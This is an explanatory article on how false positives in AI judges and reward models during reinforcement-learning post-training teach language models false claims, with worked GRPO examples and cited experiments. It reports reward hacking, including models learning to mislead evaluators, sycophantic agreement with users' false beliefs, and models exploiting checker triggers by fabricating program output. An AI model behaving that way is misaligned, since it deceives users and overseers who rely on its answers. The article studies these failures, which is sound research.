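# When the Judge Is Wrong: How Errors in an AI Judge's Score Teach Models Falsehoods, and the Safeguards Proposed

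## How a judge's score becomes what a model learns

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant that answers questions, in a second phase called post-training. Much of this phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, and a model that scores its answers is called a judge.

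If a judge accepts a false statement about a drug, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it. "Misinformation" here means the false statements that a policy learns to make, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. This definition leaves aside what the model believes. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They reasoned that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its belief about the right answer, and they saw no way to read beliefs out of a black box. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true.

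### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT, became the standard way to train models on questions that have no answer key. For InstructGPT, about 40 contract labelers ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and trained a second network, the reward model, to score any answer to a prompt with a single number, giving the answer that labelers preferred the higher score. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. A difference of 0 means that either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a difference of 2 means that the higher-scoring answer has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred.

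From then on, the training loop ran without people. The policy answered prompts from a new set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for moving far from the policy's starting behavior.

The judge gives each answer a single number, called the scalar reward. An answer may be accurate, clear, rude and too long all at once, but the judge has to combine all of this into one score, such as 0.7. The algorithm receives only that score, without the judge's reasons or any medical literature.

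### Which scorers can tell true from false

A scorer can tell a true claim from a false one only if it is given the truth (in an answer key, a trusted text or a search result) or its memory happens to contain it. The kinds of scorer in use differ a good deal in how much access they have to the truth.

Human preference labels record which answer a person liked better, but they don't show whether that person checked the facts. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first while the labelers were producing training data, and asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that a forced choice hides their uncertainty. In *Can External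 Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested people on factual accuracy alone. They generated pairs of long factual answers, planted errors in one answer of each pair, and asked three non-expert annotators to pick the better one. Excluding ties, the annotators picked correctly 76.83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

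A trained reward model learns to predict such preference labels, so where labelers prefer a fluent error, a perfect reward model would score it higher too. The labels can also come from another model. For the helpfulness part of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained the reward model on those. They tried to cancel out the effects of answer order and length, but the procedure they describe has no fact-checking step.

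A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Developers can show it a reference, meaning a trusted answer or source text to compare with. Without one, the judge is reference-free and must rely on its own memory. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, found that judges misgraded mathematics because they could not solve the problems, and sometimes misgraded basic problems that they could solve. On the planted factual errors, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, picked the right answer 63 percent of the time with a short instruction and 78 percent with a longer one that also had it write its own answer. With web search, the figures were 81 and 80 percent. Newer judges may well do better, but a reference-free judge still cannot check a claim on which its memory is wrong.

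Rubric judges work through a list of weighted criteria for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria per medical or scientific question, then combined the verdicts into one scalar reward. A criterion can give the judge a fact it lacks. For example, a judge can check whether an answer "warns that the two drugs together cause bleeding" without knowing any pharmacology. With a generic criterion such as "contains correct information", the judge still has to work out what is correct. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), though generally optimistic about imperfect scorers, concedes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of whatever checks the criteria.

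Rule-based checkers are ordinary programs rather than models. For the mathematical and coding parts of its training, *DeepSeek-R1* describes one checker that compares the number in the policy's answer box with the known solution and another that runs the policy's code against test cases. Given a correct key, the first can establish whether the boxed number is right, but a checker establishes nothing beyond its own test. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives an example from agents that must follow company rules while doing tasks. Of 71 training runs that the checker marked as successful but in breach of a rule, 26 involved legitimate actions that a badly written rule disallowed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not. Medical advice in free prose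 is mostly uncheckable too, because a program that can mark a multiple-choice answer cannot check whether a paragraph about drug interactions is true.

Current systems mix these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule checkers for logic and code, model-based checkers for science and mathematics, a model that compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference, and a rubric judge for research reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the separately trained scalar reward model with rubrics and uses the policy's own network as the judge. The developers report that this gives robust scoring with few human labels. Because the same network writes and grades the answers, a gap in its medical knowledge can affect both an answer and its grade. It is hard to establish how common such designs are because companies document them only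 in part, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer or claim, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, that both terms depend on what counts as right. If the developer cares about valid reasoning as well as the final answer, accepting a correct answer with flawed steps is a false positive. A correct diagnosis with an invented citation would raise the same issue.

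Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the automatic reward that imitates the person's rating. Training optimizes only the automatic reward. In an experiment with questions about long passages, human approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The researchers used ordinary reward signals and did not try to produce a misleading model.

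Rubrics do not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the policy still learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and that the rubric's purpose affects training only through that judge. To reduce the risk of hacking, DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. In the last stage of training, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking.

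### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeek-V4* and most open reasoning models still use. The method samples a group of G answers to one question, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes an advantage for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. An answer whose reward is above the mean has a positive advantage, and the algorithm raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in it. If the advantage is negative, the algorithm lowers those probabilities. The further the advantage is from zero, the more the probabilities change, within the limits the method sets on how far one update may move the policy.

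Suppose someone asks whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The policy writes four answers, and a reference-free judge accepts only the confident, false one. This example is invented, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists earlier findings that language-model judges favor long answers, well-formatted answers and answers that express no doubt.

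| Answer | True? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "These drugs do not interact at normal doses." | No | 1 | +1.73 |
| "Avoid this: together they can cause bleeding." | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Probably avoid it, there may be a bleeding risk; ask a pharmacist." | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know." | No claim | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 for the false answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. The false answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. As *OR Else* (2026) notes, results depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared distances by three instead of four would give +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs.

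The update contains no record that the accepted answer was false. The algorithm pushes down the two true answers and the abstention, which makes no claim, by equal amounts. If the judge had accepted only the plain warning, the warning would have received the same +1.73. If the judge had accepted both the warning and the false answer, each would have received +1, and training would have reinforced two contradictory statements about the same drugs.

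The push on a lone accepted answer also grows with the size of the group. It is +3.87 with 16 answers to a question, the number Gunjal and colleagues sampled.

One update changes the policy only slightly, but the next group of answers comes from the changed policy. If the judge keeps accepting the false claim, it will appear more often. Once three answers in four contain it, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0. Each false answer then gets an advantage of +0.58, and the one remaining answer that warns about bleeding gets −1.73. When all four contain the claim, every advantage is zero, and the rewards for this question no longer change the policy. Whether a real run goes that far depends on how often the policy produces the claim and how consistently the judge accepts it, but the direction follows from the formula. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including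 false positives.

### Measuring with a judge and training with one

The same judge does less damage when people use it only to evaluate a finished model. A false positive then makes the reported accuracy too high but doesn't change the model. Statisticians can also allow for the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and incorrect acceptance in the estimate. In the simplest version of the idea, if a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and accepts 55 percent of a model's answers overall, then half of the model's answers are right.

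In training, the judge's scores change the model being scored. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass over the questions requires some 9.2 million scores. Each time the judge scores a wrong answer as correct, training pushes the model toward that answer. As the model's answers change, error rates measured before the run may no longer describe the judge by its end. A researcher who finds a faulty judge in an evaluation can repeat the measurement with a better one, but after training the false claim is in the model's weights, and replacing the judge does not by itself remove it.

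## Why judges accept false claims

A judge accepts a false claim when its memory is wrong, when it has no text to check the claim against, or when it mistakes a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one. Researchers have studied missing evidence in a controlled experiment, but what they know about confident tone comes mostly from scattered observations.

### The judge does not know the fact

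Language models can grade answers to many questions they could not answer themselves. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), two models answered questions from HaluEval, a public dataset that pairs each question with one correct answer and a supporting text. Without the text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 31.6 percent correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6 percent. With it, they reached 92.6 and 94.8 percent. Haiku also served as a judge elsewhere in the study. Recognizing a right answer is usually easier than producing one, so the scores without the text understate what a judge can do from memory, but they suggest how often it knows little about the question.

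A judge's own wrong belief can also mislead it. On the same dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 20 percent of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54 percent when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the same judge would tend to accept a false answer that matched its own mistake.

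A judge may still share the policy's gaps when the two are separate models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical or clinical text. They warn that models of one family learn from similar data and have similar gaps, so a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text despite errors that the whole family tends to miss. They describe this mechanism but give no error rate for it.

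In the 13 studies in the review that reported a simple agreement rate, judges and medical experts agreed on 66 to 96 percent of judgments, with a median of 83 percent. These rates don't show whether the judge accepted what the experts rejected or the reverse, and they depend on which experts are chosen. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83 percent of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on ordinary medical concepts, with a kappa of 0.78 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). On concepts the researchers had altered, kappa fell to 0.24.

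### Testing reward models on facts

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models that includes a factuality test of 475 prompts, all written by people using chatbots. Nine language models answered the prompts, sometimes with instructions to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled the answers accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers assembled sets of one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set, and the researchers discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, about 30 percent. A reward model passes a set if it scores the accurate answer highest, so guessing would pass 25 percent of the sets.

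One prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and one of the false answers invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. Errors like this were easier to detect. Reward models did worst when all the inaccurate answers came from models that had not been told to make mistakes. Malik and colleagues conclude that reward models are good at detecting induced errors. A likely reason is that a model told to make a mistake often writes something odd. An unprompted mistake is a statement that some language model rated as probable, and a judge trained on similar text may well do the same.

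The policy's own mistakes during training are unprompted. But more than half of the false material in the benchmark is induced, and the experiment by Findeis and colleagues used only planted errors. The benchmark and the experiment may therefore overstate how many of a policy's real errors a judge would catch.

The highest factuality score in the 2025 paper was 87.2 percent, for a judge from the company Contextual AI. The best conventional reward model scored 84.6, Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4. Newer models probably do better, but a judge at 87.2 percent still fails to put the true answer first on about one question in eight, and GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring answer most. General-purpose models asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10 also tended to give several of the four answers the same rating, and GRPO gives a true and a false answer the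 same advantage when their ratings are equal.

The benchmark's labels have the weakness that Li and colleagues describe. If GPT-4o and Claude shared a misconception, the wrong label would pass the filter, and a reward model with the same misconception would earn a point for matching it. The researchers spot-checked examples to guard against this.

A reward model gets most of its factual knowledge from the language model it is built on. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data. The one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 74.3 on factuality, while the one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 81.3. Reward models also inherit a slight bias toward their own base model's answers, which they ranked higher than other reward models did in a test of 977 prompts answered by eight models.

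Despite this bias, developers have a practical reason to build the judge from the policy's own family. Malik and colleagues used different reward models to train a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. A reward model built on Tulu raised the average to 60.4. One built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same preference data and training settings, raised it only to 54.5, although the Llama reward model had the higher overall benchmark score (72.9 against 67.9). The average doesn't show how training affected false claims, but it was higher with the pairing of related models that Li and colleagues warn about.

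### The judge lacks the evidence

A judge that sees only the answer cannot detect some errors. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho give an example from a collection of answers written by systems that retrieve passages and answer from them. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages did not allow the cost to be determined. A judge that saw only this cautious, fluent reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage contradicted it, giving a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially rising to $400 or $500.

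The study ran this comparison on seven public datasets. Each judge graded the same outputs twice, once without the material they had to be faithful to and once with it. The material might be a news article, a set of retrieved passages or the sentence a translator had worked from. The model, the scoring and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, so any difference in verdicts came from the material or from random variation between runs.

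The clearest result is that judges were much more accurate when they had the source document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge rejects and the share of supported claims that it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as Gemini, but the three judges' scores differed by at most 0.022, with or without the document.

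The document also reduced the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejected, from 43 to 15 percent. Combined with the balanced accuracy, these figures imply that the judge accepted 40 to 44 percent of unsupported claims without the document and 26 to 30 percent with it, so the document removed only about a third of the false positives. In some datasets it barely helped. On summaries of long documents, for example, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, and the researchers suspect that the judge could not use so much text.

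These claims are about the contents of particular documents, which a model is unlikely to have memorized, so the gap may be smaller for textbook medical facts. The gap was still large on HaluEval's single-answer questions, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.852 with the supporting text.

The study's evidence that the judge finds more errors when it has the source is less secure. Of 562 errors that human annotators had marked, the judge appeared to find 366 without the source and 514 with it, about 40 percent more. These counts rely on a small language model to decide whether the judge's complaint refers to the marked error. Under a stricter rule, which requires the judge's quotations to overlap with the marked text, the judge found 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it, so the advantage disappears. But the stricter rule is also flawed, because a judge that quotes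 most of an answer as suspect gets credit for nearly every error in it. Kumar and colleagues also made numerical predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets.

The judge doesn't need the whole source. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text, it found 90.8 percent of the marked errors, compared with 92.7 percent when given the full source. With a document of similar length from a different question, it raised 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the correct one. Searching the answer for internal contradictions did not replace the source either. Adding this search cut the share of errors found from 64.8 to 29.9 percent, because the false answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

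The researchers then had language models revise their answers in response to the judge's complaints. On an instruction-following test, the original answers met 84 percent of the requirements. The revised answers met 70 percent after feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions, 87 percent after a request to revise without feedback, and 90 percent after an accurate list of the failures. Hiding the whole task from a judge is an unusually harsh condition, but the revised answers were also worse than the originals on HaluEval, where the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. These experiments did not change any model's weights, but they show that acting on an uninformed judge's verdicts can do more harm than ignoring them.

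In medicine, AI judges are rarely given retrieved evidence. Of the 134 studies Li and colleagues reviewed, 132 relied on prompt design to steer the judge, while only six had it consult retrieved material such as clinical guidelines or drug references. Some of the others gave it a patient record or a reference answer.

### The judge rewards how an answer sounds

The formula for training reward models comes from a model of human preferences, and it shows how a taste for confident answers gets into the scores. For each pair of answers, one that the labeler chose and one that the labeler rejected, training reduces the quantity

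$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

where each r is the score that the reward model gives to an answer. Suppose a labeler prefers a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. A reward model that scores the true answer 2 points higher has a loss of 2.13. One that scores the false answer 2 points higher has a loss of 0.13. Training moves the reward model toward the second set of scores, and the formula has no term for whether either answer is true.

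Labels written by language models may carry other biases. Malik and colleagues compared two collections of preference data: Tulu, with 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and Skywork, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. On each of five base models, reward models trained on Tulu scored between 8.5 and 12.9 points higher on factuality than those trained on Skywork, but were much worse at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the base, the Skywork version scored 93.7 on that test and 62.9 on factuality, while the Tulu version scored 71.3 and 74.3. A reward model can therefore be very good at recognizing responsive answers but mediocre at recognizing true ones, though the difference in size between the collections may explain part of the gap in scores.

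Prompted judges show similar weaknesses in medicine. In a review, Li and colleagues report cases in which judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, mistook clear organization for completeness, and treated an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. A judge in one medical-education study graded leniently until the researchers told it to mark more strictly. In one study of clinical summaries, some judges tracked expert opinion less closely than BERTScore did, an older automatic measure of how similar two texts are. The review doesn't estimate how often tone alone changes a verdict.

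A judge can also approve an answer because of text that has no bearing on whether it is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which such text produced false-positive rates of 35 to 66.8 percent.

### Which way judges err

Two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes, so Cai and colleagues describe a judge by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. Rule-based checkers for mathematics have a low false-positive rate but often reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which more than 38 percent of the answers a rule checker rejected were right. In two of their own training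 runs, they sent a random sample of the checker's rejections to a small language model, which overturned 23 percent in one run and 27 percent in the other. These percentages are shares of rejected answers, not of right answers, so the false-negative rate can be much lower.

Language-model judges are better known for the opposite error, but they don't always lean toward acceptance. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences from machine-written news summaries, with and without the original article and a correct summary written by a person. The table gives their results as false-positive and false-negative rates. (They use "false positive" for a right sentence that the judge flags, the reverse of the usage here.)

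| Shown to the judge with the summary | Wrong sentences accepted | Right sentences rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 16% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Human-written summary | about 5% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and human-written summary | 7% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge accepted few false sentences because it rejected nearly everything. Giving it the article made it much better overall but more than doubled its false-positive rate. A developer who looked only at false positives would have chosen the judge that saw just the human-written summary, even though that judge had the lowest balanced accuracy.

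The human-written summary did harm because a news article has many acceptable summaries. If a faithful sentence covers something the reference leaves out, the judge treats it as unsupported. The reference helped on HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy there was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the supporting text. A reference answer therefore suits a question about a drug's maximum dose better than an open request for advice on managing a disease, which can have several good answers.

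Cai and colleagues also trained four small models on mathematics problems, using either a rule checker or a language-model judge for the rewards, and compared the results on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Trained with rule checker | Trained with language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
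| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

Every model had a better average when trained with the rule checker than with the language-model judge, even though the rule checker regularly rejects right answers. Llama ended up worse than before training when the judge scored it. The two scorers differ in both their false positive and false negative rates, so this comparison alone does not show that false positives caused the judge's worse results.

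## Which judge errors training amplifies

Researchers have tested which kinds of error harm training by corrupting the verdicts of an always-correct checker in known ways. They found that a judge can err often and still train a good policy if its errors are random. But even a judge that rarely errs at first can ruin a policy if the policy learns to trigger those errors.

### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and on nothing else about the question or the answer. Let a be the judge's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − b and a wrong answer earns a. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, so only the difference between these two averages affects training:

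$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so J = 0.6, and the push toward right answers is 60 percent as strong as with a perfect judge. If half of the policy's answers are right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises this figure only to about 61 percent.

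Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how p, the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a question, changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and come to dominate if it is below zero. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information and the policy only drifts. Because of the factor p², training cannot amplify a wrong answer that the policy never gives.

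To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the tests that checked its programs. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first try.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
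| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The equation predicts that every judge with a positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, and that a low J only makes training slower. The runs were too short to confirm this. The equation leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so random errors can lower the final accuracy too.

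In the two settings with J = 0.3, the model did worse when all the errors were false positives, probably because only about 13 of every 100 answers were right before training. A judge that makes only false negatives, at a rate of 70 percent, accepts about four of those 13 and no wrong answers, so training reinforces only right answers. A judge that makes only false positives at the same rate accepts all 13, along with about 61 wrong answers. GRPO also gives larger advantages to accepted answers when they are rare. In large groups, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers, J/σ(p), is about 1.6 with the first judge and 0.7 with the second. In groups of eight, which Rad and colleagues used, the gap is still larger with the first judge, but by less.

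Under the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy gets more than half of its answers right. The rule that false positives do more harm at equal J therefore applies best to hard questions. The experimental evidence for that rule here is a difference of 1.4 points.

Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2. The judges that Kumar and colleagues tested on claims about documents had a J of 0.13 to 0.17 without the document and 0.55 to 0.59 with it. If their errors were random, even the judges without the document would train a policy in the right direction. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the direction of training depends on J for that question. A judge that is always right on 95 percent of questions and always wrong on the other 5 percent has an average J of 0.9, but on that 5 percent J is −1 and training teaches the false answer.

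### How a constant preference reverses the odds

Suppose a judge scores a particular false answer above the true one every time. Many training methods maximize the reward minus a penalty, which is a constant β multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The policy that does this best gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dividing the false answer's probability by the true answer's gives

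$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{d/\beta}$$

where d is the judge's score advantage for the false answer.

With d = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A policy that started with one false answer for every 50 true ones would end with about three false answers for every true one. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the factor to about 22,000. Under the random judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the false answer scores 0.6 lower than the true one on average. With β = 0.1, the same policy would end with about one false answer for every 20,000 true ones, even though this judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers. The formula describes training run to completion, and real runs usually stop earlier.

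In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply this formula to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. A model can word its agreement or correction in many ways, and each wording gets its own score. They show that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers is higher than the average over its correcting answers. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome.

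In an invented example, every correcting answer scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 99 percent score 0.2 and 1 percent score 1.0, for an average of 0.208. With β = 1, training cuts the odds of agreement by about 25 percent. With β = 0.1, it raises them by about 53 percent, even though the judge and its scores are the same. A developer who checked the judge on typical answers would conclude that it favors the truth, and could miss the rare wording that training then reinforces.

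The amount of change also depends on the starting model. If it almost always corrects the user, there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

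To test whether this gap predicts behavior, they sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the others. Choosing among samples does not change a model's weights, so the result supports the theory but does not show what full training would do. The 128 answers also came from a model instructed to agree with or correct the user, and reward models may score spontaneous answers differently.

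### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer, such as a word or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly. They built one flaw at a time into the checker, trained two models, and then used a correct checker to measure accuracy on 500 new sums.

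| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
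| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when trained with a judge that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points with one that accepted every answer containing "python", even though few answers contained the word at first.

The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with a different behavior. With "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer favored correct answers, and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models wrote a short program and then made up its output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the model reported −33.054.

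Egashira and colleagues measured this using what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage a correct checker would give answers containing the trigger. It is negative if those answers are worse than the policy's other answers. They trained OLMo with dozens of three-word triggers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of the untrained model's answers and had a negative conditional advantage. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions, and accuracy fell to about 2 percent. "To the result" was about as common but tended to appear in better answers, and accuracy leveled off at 68 percent. "Let me verify" tended to appear in worse answers, but in only 5.9 percent of answers overall. The model stopped using it and reached 89 percent accuracy.

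A trigger does no harm if the policy never produces it. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker had no flaw.

The error also has to be consistent. When the "python" trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. A plausible reason is that a right answer then scored twice as high, on average, as a wrong one with the trigger. When the trigger always worked, both scored the same, and the trigger was much easier to produce than a right answer.

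Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the policy could find another way to give a right answer. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. This works only if the checker accepts some form of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues point out that if it rejects every answer to the questions in some field, the policy can learn nothing from those questions.

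A judge's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts how good the trained model will be. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right number, but only in one direction, either too high or too low. It made fewer errors at first than a checker that accepted close answers in both directions, but the models trained with it were worse.

### Good enough or destructive

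Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about faulty rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for every answer in its group with a fixed probability. Without reversals, the trained model's programs had an average test score of 0.890. The score stayed within one point of this at reversal rates of up to 20 percent and was about two points lower at 30 percent. These estimates come from a few runs each, and the loss at 20 percent could be as large as 2.9 points. At 40 percent, performance dropped substantially.

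Reversing a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If 20 percent of groups are reversed, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. A wrong program that earns a reward by accident will probably not earn one the next time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues say these tests do not represent a judge that keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

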